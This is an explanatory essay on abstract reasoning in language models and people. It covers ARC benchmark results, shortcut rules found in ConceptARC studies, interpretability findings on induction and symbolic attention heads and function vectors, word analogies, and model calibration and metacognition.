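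Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only a basic understanding of objects, numbers and space. He also assumed that solvers would prefer a simple rule to a complicated one that fits equally well, so the test rewards an inductive bias towards simple rules.

### Scores on the three versions

ARC is known for being easy for people and hard for machines. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but is harder for machines, and at least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles. People in larger samples scored lower on average. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 260 people. The 40 they supervised solved about 90 per cent within three attempts,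 and the 220 who worked online solved about 80 per cent. In an earlier study that they cite, people solved 59.9 per cent of the public training puzzles at the first attempt.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent on the first version at the end of 2024, and 88 per cent when it could use more computation. The strongest models have since come close to the maximum. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with small games whose rules the player must work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's flagship model, at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, connected the model to the games through its standard software, or harness, which lets the model carry forward any notes it selects.

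ARC Prize recorded 99.9 per cent on the same day with a second harness, which manages the model's memory in a way that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did three times as well once it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figures, but a player that forgets its own reasoning between moves is at a disadvantage, so the lower figures may understate what the model can do.

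### Right answers from unintended rules

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A student who has memorised the answers performs well without being competent, and a competent student with a fever may perform badly.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, applied this distinction to three reasoning models: o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks.

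The models had one attempt at each task and had to return both the finished grid and a rule in words. In the text version, a digit from 0 to 9 represented each cell's colour, and in the visual version the models saw images. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw pictures and drew their answers in an editor.

| Per cent of grids correct | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
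|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

The o3 model did slightly better on text than people did on pictures. Some of the other differences come from the strict marking. Claude's score rises from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent if correct grids in the wrong format count, such as those with commas between the rows.

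The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it fitted the examples and used the concept the puzzle was about, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. Four of the researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, and each pair agreed on about 85 per cent of them on average, so the sorting is fairly reliable although it involves judgement.

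In one task, the grids contain several coloured shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top one and the bottom one. A human participant and Claude both wrote roughly that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for the colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples only because of the sizes and colours the designers happened to choose, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers were arbitrary labels, so recoding red as 7 would change the rule. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest shapes, did not fit the examples.

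Gemini's mistake on that task showed in its answer, but in a second task Claude used an unintended rule and still answered correctly. The task was to return the middle colour in a single row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by number and return the second smallest. For a row of three colours numbered 2, 5 and 7, in that order, both rules give 5. If the order were 5, 2, 7, the middle colour would be 2, but Claude's rule would still give 5.

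About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about the same share for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people. The models' figures come from runs in which they could use Python, where o3's accuracy was 75.6 per cent. People's rules mentioned objects, shapes and lines more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and values less often.

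### How much the comparison can bear

The human figure is less certain than o3's. For about 19 per cent of people's correct answers, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and a more even split between intended and unintended rules would still leave a clear gap. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers, so the comparison covers only correct answers.

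A more serious problem is that people never saw the text version, which represents colours as digits. Someone looking at red and blue squares cannot sort them by number, but this is an obvious thing to try with a grid of digits. People might well have used the same tricks as the models if they had been given digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that they were addressing a different claim. Others had taken high scores on the text version as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and the rules the models stated undermine that inference whatever people would do with digits. This reply seems right about the models, but it leaves open how much of the difference between models and people is due to the format.

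The stated rules are also open to doubt. In over 90 per cent of the answers that the researchers examined, the grid matched the stated rule, so the rules are at least a reasonable guide. However, they are not very stable. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, the overall proportions hardly changed, but a model's rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. One run therefore does not show that Gemini has learnt the sorting rule for that puzzle.

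### Shortcuts

Unintended rules such as Gemini's are shortcuts, and the problem is older than language models. *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes it in general terms for image recognition. The usual example is a network trained on photographs of cows in meadows. It may have learnt to recognise grass rather than cows, and nobody will notice until it is tested on a photograph of a cow somewhere else, such as a beach.

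The shortcuts in ConceptARC are more varied. Besides using the colour numbers, the models replaced spatial concepts with local checks. For "inside and outside", Gemini's rule checked whether a cell touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. In a puzzle about which overlapping shape lay at the bottom of a pile, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest part of its surrounding box. That rule would also have solved the puzzle's other test grids, so even three tests would not have exposed it. Sometimes o3 described each example separately instead of giving one rule. At other times it narrowed the answer to two plausible options and chose between them on irrelevant grounds, which gives the right answer about half the time.

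Some unintended rules are better than others. Checking whether a cell's surroundings connect to the edge is a fairly good way to define "outside", and a mathematician might prefer it. Beger and colleagues call such rules mismatches with what the designers intended, not errors. They add that people sometimes want machines to find unusual patterns, for instance when studying proteins. The mismatch matters when people expect the system to treat new cases as they would.

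A correct moral verdict also does not show which rule a model has learnt. A model that condemns both reading a sister's diary and opening a colleague's email may have learnt that prying is wrong, or it may have learnt that people disapprove of whatever happens in secret. Either rule would lead it to condemn both acts, but only the second would lead it to condemn a surprise party. Testing the model on more diaries would not reveal which rule it had learnt.

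### When accuracy understates what a model has grasped

The models' low scores on pictures seem to understate what they understood, because they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. With Python, o3 stated the rule on 40.0 per cent of the visual tasks but produced the correct grid on only 29.2 per cent. The gap was larger for Gemini, at 23.5 against 5.8 per cent, and Claude's figures were 14.4 and 6.9 per cent.

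Much of the trouble was with visual perception. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49 per cent of o3's visual answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because it let the model read the grid with image-processing software. The models still stated far fewer intended rules for pictures than for text. Either perception does not explain everything, or a model that misreads the examples has little chance of finding their rule.

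Accuracy can therefore overstate or understate competence, and we need other evidence to tell which. For example, we can ask the solver to state the rule, or to use the same rule in different ways.

### Five more uses of one rule

The three models in the ConceptARC study date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles of the first ARC version. Besides solving the puzzle in the ordinary way, the model had to do five further things with the rule:

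- write a program that carries it out
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

A person who has understood a rule should manage most of these. Those three models solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way. For each of the five models in the study, the share of puzzles on which it passed all five further tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share it solved in the ordinary way. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer and then failed every further test.

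Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The tests are also strict, since one wrong judgement about the five new pairs counts as a failure, and most of the models ran with little reasoning effort to save money. It is harder to explain in these ways why models often broke their own rule in one of the other tests even when they had already written a correct program for it.

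The public puzzles also favour the models, because some developers have reportedly trained on them. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. Team members checked that people could solve these puzzles, but the team ran no formal study with people, so it is unclear how far a typical person's score would fall on the five further tests.

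### Errors that people and machines share

People also settle on unintended rules. Ahn and colleagues found that wrong answers to the same puzzle were often identical. In one puzzle, people had to add a red segment to complete a rotating pattern. Among online participants, 54 got it right on the first attempt, and more than 54 gave one of three common wrong answers. When many people independently make the same mistake, it probably reflects a shared bias about which rules are likely.

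LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to recover the rules behind such mistakes. For each puzzle, they started with a short program that solves it correctly, written in a small programming language made for ARC. They showed a language model this program and a wrong answer, and asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program would produce that answer. They did this for every wrong answer, then ran the edited programs and kept those whose output matched, allowing a difference of one or two cells on all but the smallest grids.

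This succeeded for 49 per cent of people's 7,402 wrong answers, and for 51 to 63 per cent of the wrong answers from two reasoning models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Three habits appeared in both groups.

First, the recovered rules were too simple. On the training puzzles, the programs behind people's errors were 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. The editing procedure itself tends to shorten programs, so the researchers also ran it with the correct answer as the target. In that test, the programs became only 5 per cent shorter.

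Second, some rules fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but fails on the third. Among people's rules of this kind on the training puzzles, 41 per cent fitted the first example or examples on the screen and 17 per cent fitted the last. Perhaps people stop checking once a rule seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. But puzzle designers may tend to put the simplest examples first, which would produce the same pattern.

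Third, the most common kind of error in both groups was using the wrong feature, such as position when the rule depends on shape. It accounted for 45 per cent of the human errors that the method reproduced.

The partial fits are the most relevant to self-checking, because anyone who tried the rule on the third example would have caught the mistake. But they account for only 21 per cent of the human errors that the method reproduced. Another 2 per cent came from rules that fitted every example but gave a different answer, like i j k e in the letter puzzles. The remaining programs, more than three quarters, fitted none of the examples. Either those people were applying a rule very badly, or the recovered program is not the rule they had in mind.

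| | Correct answers (%) | How much shorter the error programs were (%) | Errors from using the wrong feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 11.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3 | 18.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0 | 23.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0 | 29.3 | 42.6 |

The second column of figures compares the programs behind a model's errors with the programs from runs that aimed at the correct answer. Models oversimplified more when they reasoned less. Partial fits also made up a larger share of the better performers' errors, at 40 per cent for Qwen against 20 per cent for GPT-OSS at low effort. So as models improve, their mistakes seem to get closer to being correct, which probably makes them harder for a person to spot.

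LeGris and colleagues interpret these patterns as a sign that both people and models save effort when they search for a rule. But how hard a puzzle was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for the models (0.30 to 0.34), while the correlations between models were higher (0.49 to 0.82). The models' errors also involved extra arithmetic two to three times as often as people's did, which resembles Gemini's treatment of colour numbers as quantities.

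These findings could be consistent with the ConceptARC study, even though some of the models' rules there were needlessly complicated. One of o3's rules, for example, took five steps to find the smallest repeating unit of a pattern. The editing method could only replace or remove lines, not add them, so it could not find a rule more elaborate than the correct program. The complicated rules may be among the errors it failed to reproduce. Also, the ConceptARC comparison with people concerned correct answers, while this one concerned wrong answers. A model might oversimplify in some cases and, when it finds no simple pattern, search for a complicated one that happens to fit.

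### Ten tests for each rule

One correct grid is weak evidence of which rule was learnt, so an obvious remedy is to use more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts. The program combines a layout (which objects are on the grid), a selector (which of them the rule affects) and an action (what happens to them). For instance, the layout might be a yellow frame with red dots around and inside it. Selecting whatever is inside the frame and turning it green makes an "inside and outside" puzzle. The same action makes an "above and below" puzzle if the selector picks objects that are above something else.

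The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each concept, and each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. They tested only models that anyone can download, so the results do not show how the strongest commercial systems of 2026 would perform.

Qwen3.5-27B did best, with an average of 63.5 per cent. It solved at least one test grid for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. On a conventional test with a single grid, it would have appeared to have learnt many rules that it could not apply reliably. Unsolvable grids do not seem to be the main reason for this gap, because for 69 per cent of the puzzles each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

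Still, 23 per cent is more than chance would produce. If the model had an independent 63.5 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right on about one puzzle in a hundred. It apparently had a dependable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, something that worked only on certain grids. But a failure on one grid out of ten might also be a slip in applying the right rule. The ConceptARC study had found such slips among the wrong answers too, and we cannot identify them from the scores alone.

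Some concepts were much harder than others. Qwen averaged 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of something and 73 per cent on "above and below", but only 40 per cent on putting things in order, 36 per cent on "same and different" and 33 per cent on counting. The "same and different" puzzles test more than the simple relation of sameness, since the solver often has to compare shapes or internal patterns spread over many rows of digits. The counting puzzles displayed the count in an unusual way, which may have made them harder.

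Another experiment suggests that the number of examples matters a great deal. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples each, the same kind of network solved all ten for 58 per cent, more than any of the language models. Additional examples rule out shortcuts that fit the first three by accident. A learner with only three examples must rely on its inductive bias to exclude such shortcuts, as Tenenbaum's participants did when they ignored "powers of two except 4 and 32".

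The researchers also looked inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists just after the model read the third example and, for each puzzle, averaged them over eight different sets of examples. Then they measured how often two puzzles that shared a feature, such as the same action, had more similar lists than two puzzles that didn't. By chance this would happen 50 per cent of the time.

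In Qwen's early layers, the lists grouped puzzles mainly by layout. In later layers they grouped them by action, so puzzles about moving objects had similar lists even when they looked different and belonged to different concepts. The figure for action peaked at 73.4 per cent, against 64.5 for the 16 concepts and 57.7 for the selector. To test whether visual similarity explained this, the researchers repeated the comparison among puzzles with similar colours, grid sizes and numbers of changed cells. The peak fell only to 71.6 per cent.

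This is some evidence that the models represent more than surface features. But they represent what happens to the objects more clearly than which objects it happens to, and in many ConceptARC puzzles the concept determines which objects change, as when only the things inside the frame turn green. A model that had the right action but the wrong rule for choosing objects would make the kind of error that LeGris and colleagues found most often, using the wrong feature. This connection is speculative, because Mondorf and colleagues established only a correlation. They did not test whether the model uses these groupings when it answers, which would require changing the numbers inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes.

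## What happens inside a model when it continues a pattern

Researchers have changed the numbers inside models to find out which ones affect the answer, using patterns much simpler than the grid puzzles. These experiments help investigate whether people and models that give similar answers reach them in a similar way, which behaviour alone cannot settle.

### Copying: the induction head

For each token (a word or piece of a word), an attention head weights each earlier token by how well it matches the current one. The head then adds information from the earlier tokens to the model's representation of the current token, in proportion to those weights. Each layer has several heads, which pick up different kinds of information.

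*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and reaches "Ms" again a page later, the heads help the model predict "Okafor".

1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token some information about the token before it. The representation of "Okafor" therefore includes the fact that "Ms" came just before.
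2. At the second "Ms", a head in a later layer searches for tokens that followed "Ms" earlier in the text, and finds "Okafor".
3. The same head raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token.

The second of these heads is called the induction head, after inductive reasoning. If B followed A earlier, the head makes B more likely when A comes up again. This is close to the habit that Hume called custom. The head also works for random tokens, so it doesn't rely on pairs that the model memorised in training.

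Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, without any change to its weights. In the models they followed through training, in-context learning improved abruptly just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at a different time too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports another correlation in a model with 66 billion weights, where the heads that mattered most for learning from examples also tended to be better at finding earlier matches.

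### From words to variables

Copying cannot solve a pattern whose words are all new. Take these three lines of invented words, the last of them unfinished:

- blick fen blick
- tor mip tor
- dax wug

The next word should be "dax", because each line follows the pattern A B A. An induction head at "wug" would have nothing to copy, because "wug" has not appeared before. Infants can recognise this pattern in new syllables, and psychologists have argued from this that human thought involves symbols, such as the A and B here, which can stand for anything.

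Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to Llama3-70B, a freely downloadable model with 70 billion weights. Some puzzles followed the pattern A B A and others A B B, as in "blick fen fen". The model completed 95 per cent of them correctly after two examples. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that act in sequence to complete the pattern.

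**Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, turn words into variables. At the second "blick", such a head matches the word to the first word in its line. It passes on mainly the position of the match rather than the word itself, which amounts to labelling the word "A". It labels the second "tor" in the same way.

**Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, continue the pattern in these labels. After "wug", they use the labels at the ends of the two finished lines, both "A", to predict another "A".

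**Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, turn the label back into a word. In the unfinished line, the word in position A is "dax", so they raise its probability.

### Swapping activity between two runs

Yang and colleagues tested this account with activation patching, which means recording part of a model's internal activity in one run and inserting it into another. If the answer changes as predicted, that part carries the relevant information. They designed the two runs carefully:

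| | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (A B A) | blick fen blick | tor mip tor | dax wug | dax |
| Run 2 (A B B) | fen blick blick | mip tor tor | wug dax | dax |

Both runs have the same words at the ends of the examples and the same correct answer. If a head carried only the words, moving its output from run 2 to run 1 should change little. If it carries the rule, run 1 should now follow A B B and give "wug". The score for each head is how much the patch increases the model's preference for "wug" over "dax":

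score = (wug − dax, after patching) − (wug − dax, before patching)

Here each word stands for the raw score the model gives it before turning scores into probabilities. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped only the two words in the unfinished line.

A fairly small number of heads had clear effects, in the expected layers and positions. Disabling them, starting with the highest scorers, quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all the heads to have the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the ordinary induction heads, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.13.

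This is good evidence that the model performs an abstract operation, at least on this puzzle. But the labels are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter. People's reasoning depends on it too, so the brain may use a similar approximate process, but their experiments don't compare the model with a brain, and they leave that question to future research.

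### Function vectors

Patching can also transfer a whole task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of word pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by a new word whose opposite the model had to supply. They recorded each head's average output over many such lists. Then they shuffled the answers so that the lists no longer showed a consistent task, inserted the averages one head at a time, and measured how much each one raised the probability of the right answer. The sum of the most effective heads' average outputs is a single list of numbers, the function vector for "opposite".

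Adding this vector to the model's activity makes it produce opposites even when it has seen no examples. Across six tasks, including translation into French and naming capital cities, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These figures cover only words that the models got right when they had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began by asking what a word means, it gave the opposite 55 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent without the vector.

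Todd and colleagues describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure that the later layers carry out. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors are largely the same as their symbolic induction heads (a correlation of 0.82). But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only at particular tokens, such as the colon before the answer. Its authors also could not use them to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

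### What more examples do

A model might build up its method as it reads more examples, or it might already have the method and need the examples only to activate it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel tested this on three models with between two and eight billion weights. The smallest, Gemma 2-2B, completed 17 per cent of A B A patterns after one example and 99 per cent after ten. As the number of examples increased, mostly the same attention heads had the strongest effects at each stage of the computation, but those effects grew up to eight times stronger. The ranking of the leading heads changed more often in Qwen 3-4B.

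Wessel then patched activity from runs with ten examples into runs with one example or none. The table shows the percentage of A B A patterns completed correctly.

| | One example | One example, patched | No examples | No examples, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 87.5 | 1.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 94.5 | 2.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 44.0 |

Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads changed these figures by less than eight percentage points. When there were no examples, the same two words led to A or B, depending on which rule the other run had followed.

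When the prompt contained no examples, injecting a function vector raised Gemma's accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. With the retrieval heads switched off, accuracy with the vector reached only 13 per cent, so the vector supplies the rule but the model still needs those heads to turn the rule into a word.

Wessel concludes that the examples strengthen a signal in a circuit that is already in the weights. If so, these models resemble Tenenbaum's ideal learner in that the examples select a rule that was available beforehand. A rule with no existing circuit may then be hard to learn from examples. But the experiments cover only two simple rules, so extending this to more complicated ones is a guess.

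The circuit's outputs were also more abstract in some of the three models than in others. In one test, Wessel used the activity of the symbolic induction heads from a run with the same rule but entirely different words. In Llama, this gave about as much improvement as activity from a run with the same words, but it gave only about two thirds as much in Gemma and half as much in Qwen.

Wessel also looked for the circuit in the letter puzzles, where Gemma had trouble moving the first letter back. Its accuracy on those puzzles rose from 17.6 to 76.4 per cent when it was given ten examples instead of two. The leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same as for A B A, but the leading abstraction heads differed. That seems reasonable, since detecting a letter's shift along the alphabet is a different task from detecting that two words are the same.

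This check is limited because Wessel analysed the letter circuit only in Gemma and did not repeat the patching between runs with more and fewer examples. She also used only puzzles the model had answered correctly, so her results give little evidence about what goes wrong when a model fails, which was the main subject of the dispute over letter puzzles. Using only correct answers also left only four usable pairs for the backward rule after two examples.

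### The same answers by another route

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch only on patterns such as A B A and A B B. The networks developed abstraction heads like those in Llama but applied the rule differently. They kept the two words of the unfinished line in separate parts of their internal representation, rather than predicting a label and then looking up the word. The rule determined whether the two parts were swapped before the network read out its answer.

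The training examples also affected the method the networks used. In one experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to role A and others to role B during training. A network could then succeed by learning which words belonged to which role, without learning the rule. When every word had a fixed role, the networks still did almost perfectly on new puzzles of the same kind.

To see what such a network had learnt, Li and Webb replaced its average internal activity for one rule with its average activity for the other. This switched the answer 98 per cent of the time when every word could play either role, but hardly ever when each word had a fixed role. Networks that had learnt fixed roles with a vocabulary of only 100 words also failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, although networks with much larger vocabularies did not.

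The fixed roles are a shortcut like those in the grid puzzles, and a network might learn a similar shortcut about morality. If it were trained on stories in which stepmothers always do the harm, it might learn who tends to be guilty rather than what makes an act wrong. More varied stories would make this less likely, if Li and Webb's results carry over to such cases. In their experiments, the variety of the training data mattered more than the network's design, and even a network with no attention heads reached the same result on the switching test when its training data were varied enough.

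These networks are small, with fewer than 100 million weights, so they may not show how large language models acquire their circuits. But they show that two artificial networks can continue A B A correctly by different methods. So infants and Llama could both recognise the pattern while having little in common internally.

### Word analogies as parallelograms

In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson suggested that when people reason by analogy, they represent concepts as points in a mental space and relations as steps between them. In their theory, a person completes "kitten is to cat as puppy is to …" by taking the step from kitten to cat and repeating it from puppy.

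Suppose each animal has two coordinates, one for maturity and one for how dog-like it is. Let kitten be (1, 1), cat (5, 1) and puppy (2, 6). Then:

cat − kitten + puppy = (5, 1) − (1, 1) + (2, 6) = (6, 6)

If dog is at (6, 5) and no other word is closer, the answer is "dog". The kitten, the cat, the puppy and the predicted point form the corners of a parallelogram. Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which a program calculates from the words that occur near each other in text. The method is less impressive with real vectors because the predicted point is often closest to one of the three words in the question, so the program has to exclude those words to get the expected answer.

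*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to 846 such problems from six language models and from people in an earlier study. The researchers had 390 people rate a large sample of the completed analogies from 1 to 7. Five of the six models received slightly higher average ratings than people did, by at most 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to …", models produced "shock", which the raters preferred to any human answer.

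The models' advantage over people disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer to each problem, and two of the models then did slightly worse than people. Models gave their most common answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people. The models' advantage therefore came mainly from avoiding the weaker answers that some people gave, which may be partly due to a setting that stopped some models from choosing improbable words.

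Raters preferred answers that fitted the parallelogram more closely in a standard set of word vectors. But Liu and colleagues found little sign that the models work out analogies by this kind of arithmetic. When they looked for parallelograms in the internal activity of the four models they could inspect, the fit predicted people's ratings much less well. The parallelogram seems to describe what makes an answer good, but not how a person or a model finds it.

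Function vectors differ from these steps between words, as the example of opposites shows. If adding a fixed step turned "hot" into "cold", adding it again would have to turn "cold" back into "hot", but taking the same step twice returns to the starting point only if the step is zero. The vector for opposites can work in both directions because it triggers a further computation instead of moving every word by the same amount.

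### What models represent about stories

Stories are closer to moral analogies than single words are. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories that people wrote to illustrate proverbs. In one, somebody recalls the tears and hardship of starting a business and regrets none of it. In another that illustrates the same proverb, a young presenter in a village meets one obstacle after another and becomes stronger. Given one story, the task is to rank a set of others so that those illustrating the same proverb come first, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

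McGovern and colleagues compared the answers of small Llama models with the results of a probe, a simple program trained to read a particular kind of information from a model's internal activity. For story analogies, the two methods gave almost the same poor score, about 0.35. The models' internal activity did not seem to contain better information about the analogies than their answers showed, at least none that the probe could detect.

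The gap in the paper's title comes from a different task, finding phrases with parallel form in the Latin sermons of Augustine. The probe scored 0.93 on this task, while the smallest Llama's own answers scored only 0.18. But parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a program that used only the distance between them scored 0.98, so the probe may have picked up little more than position. Even when a probe finds the right information, this does not show that the model uses it, so patching provides stronger evidence.

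McGovern and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the story task, and both scored about 0.82. These two models can evidently match stories by their point much better than the small Llamas. But outside researchers cannot probe or patch GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 to find out how they do it, because their developers have not released the weights.

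## Do language models know when they are wrong?

Learned systems are often criticised for lacking metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Metacognition includes several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. Its stated confidence may match how often it is right. It may be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It may also use its confidence to decide when to check an answer, withhold it or ask for help.

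### Ten answers

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. The first assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90 per cent to each right answer and 60 per cent to each wrong one.

| | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 70% sure | 70% sure | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second system | 90% sure | 60% sure | 0.25 | 1 |

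The first system is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But that confidence does not show which three answers are wrong. The second is poorly calibrated, since its answers at 60 per cent are never right and its answers at 90 per cent always are. It is still more useful, because a user can discard every answer below 75 per cent and keep seven right ones.

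The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. For the second system it is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.25. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. There are 21 such pairs here. The first system has the same confidence in both answers in every pair, so it scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The second system always has higher confidence in the right answer, so it scores 1.

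Anyone who knew the second system's record could fix its calibration by reading "90" as certainly right and "60" as certainly wrong. Reinterpreting the first system's scores in this way would not show which of its answers were wrong. A system can therefore have an excellent calibration score and still be unable to identify any of its errors.

Real models usually fall in between. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which scored 0.778 for discrimination on multiple-choice questions but was overconfident.

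### Stated confidence, in models and in people

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models answer questions and then asked them separately whether each answer was true. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to "true". According to Steyvers and Peters, this and later work found that larger models tend to be better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the strongest form of the complaint, that a model has no information about its own accuracy, was already doubtful in 2022.

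The probabilities that a model computes usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. This is partly because of the scale on which models rate their confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a study by Dai in which models used a scale from 0 to 100. More than three quarters of the ratings fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative results. Fine-tuning may also contribute, because developers train models towards the answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that express no doubt.

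Psychologists have long found that people are overconfident too. When Cash and colleagues gave people and models the same tasks in 2024, both tended to overrate their answers, and their confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Commercial models have done better than people at this on a few tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, although Liu and colleagues caution that these experiments tend to be small.

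Cash and colleagues did find that people could adjust their confidence after a task to reflect how well they had done, which the models struggled to do. This difference seems to matter more than average overconfidence. Someone who has just done badly in a quiz has a reason to doubt her next answer, and a model that does not lower its confidence after doing badly will keep misleading its user at the same rate.

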